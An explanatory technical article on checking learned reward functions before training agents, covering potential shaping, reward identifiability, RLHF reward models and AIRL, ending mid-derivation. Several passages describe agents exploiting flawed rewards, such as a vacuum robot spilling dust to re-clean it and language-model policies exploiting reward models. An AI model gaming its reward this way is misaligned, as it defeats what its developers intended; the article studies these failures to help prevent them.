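# Inspecting and Transforming Learned Reward Functions Before Training on Them

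## Learned rewards and the case for checking them before training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. The score comes from a reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent takes. In chess, a programmer can simply write a function that gives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Most practical tasks have no such simple rule, so engineers fit a reward function to human data, such as recordings of people doing the task or people's judgements about which of two attempts went better. This learned reward may differ from what those people wanted, in which case an agent trained on it learns to do the wrong thing well. Because the learned reward is a function, an engineer can check its outputs on chosen inputs, compare it with other rewards and change it before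 training starts.

### States, actions and returns

The state s of a robot vacuum cleaner is everything that currently matters for its task: which room it is in, which rooms are dirty, and how much charge it has left. An action a is something it can do next, such as driving to the next room or cleaning the one it is in. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. For example, when the robot tries to drive from the hall to the kitchen, it has a 90% chance of getting there and a 10% chance of catching on a rug and staying in the hall. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, such as "clean this room if it is dirty, otherwise drive to the next one".

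The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives a number to each step from state s by action a to next state s′. Suppose it pays 1 for a step in which a room goes from dirty to clean, and 0 for any other. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory τ, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later ones reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

g(τ; r) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If the robot cleans the hall, drives to the kitchen and cleans that, its rewards are 1, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81. If the robot catches on the rug once, it cleans the kitchen one step later and the return drops to 1.729. Because the return depends partly on luck, we judge a policy by its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it might produce. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

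This framework is the Markov decision process. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes reward learning as the same problem without the reward. The designer knows the possible states, the actions and the discount factor, and can observe the dynamics by letting the agent act, but has to get the reward from people.

Even for a vacuum cleaner, the rule above has a loophole. A robot that can open its own dust bin scores highest by repeatedly spilling the dust and cleaning it up until the battery runs out. The designer can patch the rule, and then fix any flaws in the patch, but in a higher-stakes task may not think of every loophole in time.

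### Learning the reward first and the policy second

The usual remedy has two stages. In the first, people supply data and an algorithm fits a reward to it. When the data consists of demonstrations, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the algorithm looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. When the data consists of preference comparisons, a person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the algorithm looks for a reward that gives higher totals to the stretches people picked. A neural network that computes a learned reward is called a reward model. In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the total learned reward. The data from people affects this stage only through the learned reward, so any errors in that reward become part of what the policy is trained to maximise.

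One could train a robot to copy its demonstrators directly instead of learning a reward. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) gives transfer as the main reason to learn the reward. A route copied from one flat is useless in another, but a reward for clean rooms applies in both, and a new policy trained on it can learn to move around the new furniture. This works only if the reward is also correct outside the flat where people gave their data, and the data may not be enough to ensure that. As Gleave and colleagues note, many different reward functions lead to the same demonstrations.

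### Training a policy and watching it

People commonly judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and seeing what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, where a rollout is a trajectory that the trained policy produces. The method tests behaviour, which is what people ultimately care about, but it takes a lot of computation in complex environments. Jenner and Gleave point out that this makes it hard to compare several candidate rewards quickly.

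Training a policy is also an unreliable way to test a reward, because a good reward can fail. If the vacuum cleaner earns reward only in a distant bedroom and never happens to reach it during training, it will learn nothing, however well the reward matches its owner's wishes. The engineer sees a robot sitting in the hall, but a faulty reward could produce the same behavior. She cannot tell from the rollouts alone whether to repair the reward or the training algorithm.

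The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong reward, is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. Gleave and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward also ranks A first, but it ranks C above B. An agent trained on it goes to A, as the user wants, so the reward is accepted. When the agent is later used where it can't reach A, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

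Suppose the states A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the user, but the learned reward gives them 3, 1 and 2. The user's values are the ground-truth reward, which in an experiment is known to the experimenter but hidden from the learning algorithm. The trained policy's regret is how much less ground-truth return it collects than a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. While A is reachable, both policies collect 3 and the regret is zero. If A is closed off, the policy trained on the learned reward goes to C and collects 1, when it could have collected 2 at B. If the states are rooms in a flat, shutting one door is enough to cause this. More rollouts with the door open would not have revealed the error, because a policy that always reaches its first choice gives no evidence about its second.

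Testing in more environments is only a partial solution. Jenner and Gleave observe that it is often hard to specify which dynamics a reward should handle, and that even when this is possible, training and evaluating a policy for each one is usually infeasible.

Errors like the swap of B and C can occur even when the data is collected carefully. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapts an example about a car in which a dashboard indicator lights up whenever the human driver brakes. An agent that learns its reward from watching the driver may assign positive reward to braking when the indicator is on. The indicator accompanies good braking in all the recordings, but the driver braked because of something on the road. Nothing in the recordings contradicts the mistaken reward, and Michaud and colleagues judge that a policy trained on it would probably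 be unsafe.

### Reading the reward itself

The simplest argument for checking learned rewards directly is that it can reveal a fault without training anything. In the three-state example, anyone who knew the user's wishes could have found the fault by looking at the learned reward's values at B and C. Where a ground-truth reward exists, the check can be automatic: EPIC, a distance proposed by Gleave and colleagues, measures how far the learned reward is from the true one. But people mostly learn rewards for tasks where they have no ground-truth reward to compare with. Someone then has to look at the learned reward and judge whether it is what they meant, which is only worth attempting if a person can read it.

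Michaud and colleagues argue that learned reward functions may be interpretable, or at least easier to interpret than policies. They use an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives you to the airport in a city you do not know. You cannot predict any of the turns, but you can confidently predict that you will end up at the airport, because the goal is simple even though the route is complicated. The same may be true of trained agents, and Michaud and colleagues expect the difference to grow. The complexity of what humans want should stay constant or increase slowly, while the policies of more capable agents could rapidly become harder to understand. On this view, the reward function is a better place than the policy to look for errors in reward learning.

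The argument is limited, as its proponents acknowledge, because human objectives are not simple either. If they were, people would write them down and not need reward learning. "Get to the airport" leaves out the speed limit, the pedestrians and the passenger's comfort, all of which a reward for driving has to include. So the claim is comparative, and it rests partly on a forecast about how agents will develop.

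An engineer works with a function that encodes an objective, often inside a neural network, rather than with the objective itself. Even a simple objective can have a complicated encoding. Potential shaping, for example, adds terms to a reward that largely cancel along a trajectory, so the best behaviour stays the same but the individual reward values become much harder to interpret.

Direct inspection is also fallible. Michaud and colleagues found that their tools highlighted changes in a reward's output that did little harm to the policy trained on it. They also warn that the tools may miss faults and could give engineers a false sense of security. Rollouts therefore remain useful after inspection, but inspection can catch some faults earlier and with fewer resources, including faults that the test environment conceals.

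### The same vocabulary for language models

A language model that answers questions is a policy. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the dynamics are trivial because each token is added to the end of the text. In practice the reward model usually gives one score to the finished response, so it is convenient to treat the whole response y to a prompt x as a single action with reward r(x, y). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same two stages as training the robot. First, people compare pairs of responses and an algorithm fits a reward model to their choices. Then reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that score well.

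The dynamics of a plain question and answer never change, but users send prompts unlike those used in training. A reward model can rank responses well on one kind of prompt and badly on another, and testing it only on the first kind will not reveal the problem.

Learned reward models are now one of several sources of reward. Where a program can check the outcome, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or code that must pass tests, developers can use that check as the reward. For open-ended requests, many use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to the response to produce a single score. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as increasingly the default for such tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) criticizes reward models trained on preferences for overfitting superficial features such as length, formatting and annotators' biases.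 According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models that output only a score, and the model being trained now also acts as the grader, with rubrics to guide the training data. *GLM-5* (2026) reports a mixture of fixed rules, learned outcome reward models and language models used as graders. It keeps the outcome reward models because their scores vary little and training with them is efficient, although policies exploit them more easily. At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues saved a learned reward model for the last of eight training stages in *Rufus-Air* (2026), so that the policy would have less time to learn to exploit it. The alternatives to learned reward models raise the same worry, since rubric scores depend heavily on the model that applies the rubric, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes.

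The Amazon work also illustrates the choice between inspecting a reward model and training on it at this scale. Chang and colleagues took an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and considered three public datasets as sources of prompts. Before training, they used the model to score the recorded responses that people had chosen and rejected. It separated the two most clearly on HelpSteer3, where the average scores were 9.60 and 2.95, a gap of about 6.7. On HH-RLHF, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41, a gap of about 4.2. Choosing by that gap would have favored HelpSteer3, but in the training runs, reward on HelpSteer3 prompts rose slowly while the model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The team trained the final model on a filtered version of HH-RLHF.

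Chang and colleagues attribute the HelpSteer3 failure to the reward model, which they say could not reliably score those broader and more complex prompts. They may well be right, but progress could also be slow because the policy itself finds it hard to improve on those prompts. As with a vacuum cleaner, a training run does not separate the two explanations. The check before training was a weak form of inspection, because an average over old responses is a poor guide to how the reward model will score the new ones a policy writes. The reward model has about eight billion parameters, far fewer than the 106 billion of the model it helped to train, but still too many for anyone to read the way they could read three numbers.

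### Inspecting, rewriting and correcting

Engineers can inspect a learned reward, rewrite it without changing behaviour, or correct it so that behaviour changes. The three-state example can illustrate all three. An engineer inspects the reward by looking up the values at A, B and C, and notices that C scores above B. A trained network will seldom output values as neat as 3, 1 and 2, and might output 41.3, 39.3 and 40.3 instead. Subtracting 38.3 from each value makes the order, and therefore the fault, easier to see. This rewrite doesn't fix the fault, because an agent choosing among the three states makes the same choice as before, whichever of them it can reach.

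Swapping the values of B and C is a correction because it changes what the agent does when A is out of reach. Chang and colleagues also made a correction when they lowered the positive scores of over-long responses to reduce the incentive for length. With one choice among three states, it is easy to tell a rewrite from a correction. Over many steps it is harder, because a change that preserves the best policy under one set of dynamics can alter it under another.

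## Reward changes that leave behaviour the same

Two reward functions can give different rewards for every step an agent takes and still lead to exactly the same behaviour. Anyone who inspects a learned reward has to know which differences are harmless. Otherwise they may mistake a harmless difference for a fault, or try to simplify the reward and change the behaviour it leads to. The largest family of harmless differences comes from potential shaping, which began as a method for making agents learn faster.

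### Potential shaping

Learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers may add small rewards for progress. Klassen (2016) describes a case where this went wrong in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm were teaching a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

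The fault appears even in a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and G. The agent can move forward, move back or stay, and moving back from A leaves it in A. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent that starts in A and walks straight to G has a return of 0.81. Adding a bonus of 1 for every forward step raises that return to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, but an agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever gets 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy no longer reaches G.

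Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such bonuses safely. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to every step the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that climbs to a higher potential earns a bonus, and it pays the bonus back if it returns. With potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0 for A, B, C and G, the corridor's rewards become:

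| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| C to G | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7 |
| C back to B | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 |
| Stay in A, B or C | 0 | 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 |

Shaping has changed every reward, but it has raised the return from A of all three policies by the same amount, −Φ(A) = 3. The straight walk to G now returns 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.81, up from 0.81. Staying in A for ever earns 0.3 a step, for a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, where it used to earn nothing. Shuttling between A and B also returns 3. Walking to G is therefore still better than the other two by 0.81.

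The proof that this always happens takes one line. Over a trajectory of n steps, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent enters it and subtracted when the agent leaves, so the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the trajectory never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the policy because no policy controls its starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

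The same cancellation happens from any state along the way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) states that shaping lowers the expected return from a state s by Φ(s), and lowers the expected return after taking a particular action in s by the same amount. The difference between the two, called the advantage, therefore does not change. In cell C, before shaping, moving forward was worth 1, staying 0.9 and moving back 0.81, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. After shaping, they are worth 2, 1.9 and 1.81.

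A potential does not have to resemble a distance to the goal. For example, Φ could be the best return available from each state, which is 0.81 in A, 0.9 in B, 1 in C and 0 in G. Every forward step, including the step into G, then gives a reward of exactly 0, and every other step gives slightly less than 0. The agent can tell a good action from a bad one by its immediate reward, but the reward function is much harder for an engineer to interpret because nothing in the rewards singles out G as the goal.

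Equivalent rewards can differ in how easily an agent learns from them. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return after each action, called a Q-value. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner that adds the potential to its initial Q-values makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Initial Q-values can greatly affect learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the best available return as the potential. Agents whose Q-values all started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. So two rewards may be equivalent even if training succeeds on one and fails on the other.

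### What happens when an episode ends

The proof needs more care when trajectories stop, because the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) has not shrunk to zero after a finite number of steps, and the agent's choices affect both where and when it stops. Requiring every terminal state to have a potential of zero, as G did above, solves this problem. If G instead had a potential of −2 and the other cells had 0, entering G would give a reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the best policy would be never to finish.

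Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 100 and entering the second gives 0, so the agent should choose the first. If a designer assigns the first a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1,000, the rewards become 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, and the agent prefers the second for any γ above 10/99, or roughly 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving the shaping term out of the final step, but he points out that this does not work, because the potentials of the states just before the end can cause the same distortion.

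Time limits raise the same problem. If a programmer stops every episode after 200 steps, the state the agent reaches at step 200 is terminal for that trajectory, so its potential at that step must be zero. The same state keeps its ordinary potential in a trajectory that passes through it earlier.

Adding the same constant c to every reward may also change which behaviour is best if the task can end. If the task goes on for ever, the change is just potential shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, as Gleave and colleagues note. In the corridor, which ends at G, adding c = 1 makes walking to G return 3.52 and staying in A for ever return 10, so the agent does better by staying. Proper shaping would use a potential of −10 in A, B and C and 0 in G. The reward for the step into G would then be 11, which makes up for the extra 1 the agent no longer collects on each later step. Walking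 to G would return 10.81, against 10 for staying. Müller and Kudenko found that an earlier analysis of constant shifts had missed this condition. Subtracting 38.3 from the values of three rooms, as in the previous section, was safe because the agent made a single choice and every option took one step.

### Why no other addition is always safe

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. If a designer adds a function F(s, a, s′) to the reward that cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then there are dynamics and an original reward for which the addition changes the optimal policy. According to Gleave and colleagues, such an addition can make every previously optimal policy suboptimal.

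Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting. The added reward F must sum to zero around every closed loop, so that the agent cannot gain reward by going round in circles, as it could with the bicycle bonus.

The argument with discounting has two steps. Suppose first that F depends on the action, so that F is larger for action a than for action b by some margin even though both lead from s to s′. Choose an original reward that is larger for b than for a by half that margin. Adding F then changes the better action from b to a.

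The remaining functions depend only on the two states, F(s, s′). For any state z, there are possible dynamics in which the agent can go from any state straight to z and remain there. Let T(s) be the discounted total that F adds when the agent does this from s. If the agent passes through another state s′ first, F adds F(s, s′) + γT(s′). If the two totals agree for every pair of states, then F(s, s′) = T(s) − γT(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −T. If they differ for any pair, F adds more to one route than to the other, and it reverses their ranking when the original reward gives the other route a total that is higher by half the difference.

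The theorem covers reward changes that preserve the best policy under all dynamics. An engineer who knows the dynamics and is sure they won't change can safely make other changes too. In the corridor, she could subtract 100 from the reward for every step back, which is neither shaping nor a constant shift, and the best policy would still be to walk forward. But if the layout changed so that the only way to G started with a step back, the penalty would stop the agent from ever going there.

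### Scaling and redistribution

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number λ multiplies every return by λ, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Gleave and colleagues combine this with shaping and call two rewards equivalent when

r₂(s, a, s′) = λr₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some positive λ and some bounded potential. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics and wherever the agent starts. Their distance, EPIC, ignores such differences by first putting each reward into a canonical form.

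Another kind of change is harmless only under particular dynamics. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner tries to cross a rug into the kitchen, and half the time it gets through and half the time it gets stuck in the hall. One reward function gives 1 for the attempt, whatever the outcome. Another gives 2 for reaching the kitchen and 0 for getting stuck. Both give 1 on average, so every policy does equally well under either. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states s′ without changing the average for each state and action. The term also covers any change to the reward for steps that can never happen, since these don't affect the average.

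Now the owner flattens the rug, and the robot gets through 90% of the time. The attempt is still worth 1 under the first reward, but under the second it is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 on average. If the robot could earn 1.5 under either reward by doing something else, that alternative would be the better choice under the first reward, and the attempt would be better under the second.

The gap can be arbitrarily large. A reward of −9 for reaching the kitchen and 11 for getting stuck also averages 1 on the old rug, but it averages −7 on the flattened one. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics of two environments differ, S′-redistribution in the first can give an action any average reward in the second. This is possible only if the reward can vary with the next state, because otherwise there is nothing to redistribute.

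### What the data fixes and what a use tolerates

These transformations matter for learned rewards because rewards that differ only by them often fit the data equally well. Statisticians call such a reward partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of candidates rather than a single one.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues describe a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data it would produce, such as an expert's policy. They describe a use of the reward as a function g, which might compute an optimal policy. A learning algorithm may return any reward that fits the data, so the use is safe only if g(r₁) = g(r₂) whenever f(r₁) = f(r₂). In other words, any change to the reward that leaves the output of f the same must also leave the output of g the same.

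The same table can serve for both sides, because a policy can be what the algorithm observes or what the engineer wants to compute. Skalse and colleagues give exact results for three kinds of policy in a fixed environment:

| Policy | How it chooses actions | Reward changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Takes all the best actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution |
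| Boltzmann-rational | Takes an action with probability proportional to exp(A*(s, a)/β) | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Maximum causal entropy | Maximises return plus a bonus for randomness | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |

Here A* is the advantage under optimal behaviour and β is a temperature, with higher values making choices more random. The first row has the most room for error. It allows any new reward r₂ for which some function Ψ of the state satisfies

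E[r₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The expectation is over the next state, and Ψ is the best return available under the new reward. In plain terms, bad actions can become much worse or slightly better, as long as they stay worse than the best one. The charge of 100 for stepping back in the corridor is an example.

Positive scaling is missing from the other two rows. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but less often when they lose more reward, so the frequency of its mistakes contains information about the size of the reward. In cell C, with β = 0.1, it moves forward 66% of the time, stays 24% and moves back 10%. Potential shaping doesn't change these figures because it doesn't change the advantages. Doubling every reward changes them to 86%, 12% and 2%. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the scale, but this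 is impossible without knowing β, since halving β would have had the same effect.

All the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behaviour have the same optimal policies in that environment, so an engineer can use any of them to compute an optimal policy there. A reward learned from optimal demonstrations, however, may give the wrong Boltzmann-rational policy. For example, perfect demonstrations cannot distinguish the original corridor reward from one with a penalty of 100 for stepping back, but the two rewards produce different Boltzmann-rational policies. The maximum-entropy row is relevant to AIRL, which learns rewards from demonstrations and assumes a maximum-entropy demonstrator.

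Even when the goal is only to find an optimal policy, comparisons can provide too little information. Suppose people compare single outcomes worth 0, 1 and 3 to them and never make a mistake. Their answers reveal only the order of the outcomes, so values of 0, 1 and 1.5 would fit equally well. Now suppose an agent must choose between getting the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average under the true values, so the agent should take it, but an agent using the learned values would refuse it because they make it worth only 0.75. Noisier answers would help if people made more mistakes when two options were closer in value, in the pattern the algorithm assumes, because the error rates would then reveal how far apart the values are.

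Different data sources can also resolve each other's ambiguities. We cannot tell from the robot's policy on the original rug whether it is rewarded for trying to reach the kitchen or for getting there. We can tell from the returns of individual trajectories, because they include what the robot received when it got stuck. Observing behaviour on both rugs would also help, since the average rewards at two different sets of odds are enough to work out the two separate rewards. Skalse and colleagues found that most data sources are ambiguous in similar ways within a single environment, so they recommend using data from several.

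Transfer to a new environment is much harder to guarantee. Demonstrations cannot rule out S′-redistribution, which allows almost any reward wherever the dynamics have changed. This is awkward for the whole approach, since transfer is the main reason to learn a reward. But this is a worst-case result. The data permits a reward like −9 and 11, but a learning algorithm may not produce one. Algorithms tend to be biased towards some rewards, and a designer can rule out the problem by using a reward that ignores the next state, if the task can be described that way.

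All of these results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the demonstrator behaves, and neither assumption is realistic. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a wrong model cannot make up for data that would be too ambiguous under the right one. They also cite behavioural research suggesting that people do not discount the future by a constant factor γ at each step. For such demonstrators, the usual shaping formula no longer describes the ambiguity that remains about the reward, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) replaces it with other forms of potential shaping.

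### Equivalent rewards for language models

For language models, where a whole response counts as one action with reward r(x, y), the question of equivalence is much simpler. Developers who train on a reward model commonly subtract a penalty when the policy π drifts away from a reference model π_ref, typically the model they started from. The aim is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

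where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does this best is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, replace r(x, y) in the objective by β log[Z(x)π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which is the same formula rearranged. The reference model cancels, and what remains is β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)]. That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is never negative and is zero only when they are the same.

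Adding a number c(x) to the reward that depends on the prompt but not on the response multiplies the numerator by exp(c(x)/β) for every response. It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the policy does not change. Skalse and colleagues prove that adding a function to the exponents of a distribution like this one leaves it unchanged only if the function is constant. So for a fixed reference model and β, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when, for the responses the reference model could produce, their difference depends only on the prompt.

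Potential shaping reduces to this shift when an episode has one step. The prompt is the starting state and the finished response is terminal, with potential zero, so the shaping term is −Φ(x). If a developer gives rewards token by token instead, shaping can change the reward at every token. For example, it could add a bonus for a promising opening and subtract it by the end, without changing how complete responses to the same prompt compare.

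The shift also affects how to read a reward model's scores. In the Amazon work described earlier, the responses people had chosen scored far higher on one dataset than on another. This alone is not evidence that the higher-scoring responses were better, because adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would change both averages without changing the optimal policy. The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses is more informative, because both answer the same prompts and the constants cancel.

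Multiplying the reward by λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The optimal policy then picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards or halving β raises this to 88%. Scaling the reward therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the developer multiplies β by the same factor.

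Other increasing transformations keep the order of the responses but change the policy in ways that no choice of β can undo. For example, if the reference model considers three responses equally likely, their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and β = 1, the policy chooses the best response 84% of the time. Lowering that response's reward to 1.5 preserves the order, but the policy then chooses it only 55% of the time and chooses the middle response 33% of the time, up from 11%. Some developers deliberately apply such transformations, such as the log-sigmoid function, to limit how much a policy gains from very high scores.

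The same change has no effect if the developer uses the reward for best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves the choice unchanged, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 therefore lead to the same choice as rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5, although the two sets are not equivalent for training.

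## Why rewards learned from demonstrations contain shaping

An expert may choose an action because it brings reward immediately or because it leads to reward later. Demonstrations show which action the expert chose but not why. A learning algorithm can therefore put reward on the steps that lead to a goal as well as on the goal itself, or instead of it, and the learned reward then contains potential shaping that nobody added on purpose. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces AIRL, an algorithm that tries to separate the reward from the shaping by learning them as two functions, so an engineer can examine each on its own.

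### What demonstrations leave open

In inverse reinforcement learning, far too many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of 0 for everything makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert did in each state, and 0 for anything else, also fits the demonstrations, but it only describes her habits. If someone later builds a wall across her usual route, an agent trained on this reward will walk into it.

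Many algorithms narrow the choice by assuming a maximum-entropy expert, whose bonus for randomness makes the frequencies of her actions informative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains unknown even then. If an observer knows the dynamics and the expert's exact policy π, the rewards that fit are those of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

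where λ is the weight of the randomness bonus and v can be any function of the state. Whichever v the observer picks becomes the value function of the resulting reward, meaning the best return available from each state, with the bonus included. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 64 numbers. The policy supplies only 48, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 16 are the values of v, one for each state, and the policy gives no information about them.

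### How AIRL works

AIRL borrows its method from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. In AIRL the policy produces the imitations. Training goes as follows:

1. Collect trajectories from the expert, and start with an untrained policy and discriminator.
2. Run the current policy to collect the agent's own trajectories.
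3. Train the discriminator to classify steps as the expert's or the agent's. It estimates the probability that a step is the expert's as D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)], where π is the agent's current policy and f is the function being learned.
4. Update the policy, with any reinforcement learning algorithm, to earn a high total of log D − log(1 − D).
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose that in one cell of a corridor, the expert moves forward 66% of the time, stays 24% and moves back 10%, while the untrained agent does each a third of the time. If both visit the cell equally often, the best discriminator assigns a 66% probability that a forward step came from the expert, compared with 42% for a stay and 23% for a backward step. The agent's rewards for these actions are 0.68, −0.33 and −1.20, so it learns to move forward more often.

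Substituting the formula for D into log D − log(1 − D) gives f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The −log π(a|s) term is a bonus for actions the agent rarely takes, so it rewards randomness. Training the policy on this expression is therefore maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

Training has succeeded when the agent behaves exactly like the expert. The discriminator can then only guess, so D is ½ everywhere and exp(f(s, a)) must equal π(a|s). Since π is now the expert's policy, f(s, a) is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a. In the example, f is −0.42 for moving forward, −1.43 for staying and −2.30 for moving back. For an action the expert never takes, f would have to be minus infinity, so *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, in the documentation of the software library imitation, warns that the expert's policy must be stochastic.

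A maximum-entropy expert takes action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where the Q-value and the state value V both include the randomness bonus. The log of this probability is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Cao and colleagues' formula gives the advantage as the reward when v = 0 and λ = 1.

### A reward tied to its training environment

When each action has a certain outcome, the advantage is

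A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

for a true reward r(s) that depends only on the current state. This is the true reward after shaping with the expert's value function as the potential. In the corridor, nearly the same potential hid the goal.

Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward, because it scores each action by what was optimal in the training environment. Potential shaping preserves the best policy under all dynamics only if the shaping term uses the state the agent actually reaches. The function f(s, a) doesn't take that state as an input, so it contains the potential of the state to which the action led during training.

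Their proof includes an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent returns to S from either one. The true reward is 1 for each step out of A, −1 for each step out of B and 0 for steps out of S. Shaping with potentials of 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for S, without discounting, moves the reward to the choice in S, so that a earns 1, b earns −1 and returning earns 0. Action a is better under both rewards. But if the destinations are swapped so that a leads to B, an agent trained on the shaped reward still chooses a and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

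Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. They state that a reward with this property for all dynamics must depend only on the current state, which is too strong. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the real next state, to a state-only reward makes it depend on two states but doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics. Their example does show that a reward that depends on the action can give the wrong policy when the dynamics change.

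### Separating the reward from the shaping

Their remedy is to build the shaping formula into the discriminator. AIRL replaces the single function f(s, a) by

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is meant to learn the reward and h the potential. If g could also depend on the action, it could learn the whole advantage by itself and leave h at 0. A g that sees only the state cannot do this in general.

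At the optimum f must still equal the advantage, so for every possible step

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Moving everything that depends on s′ to one side gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

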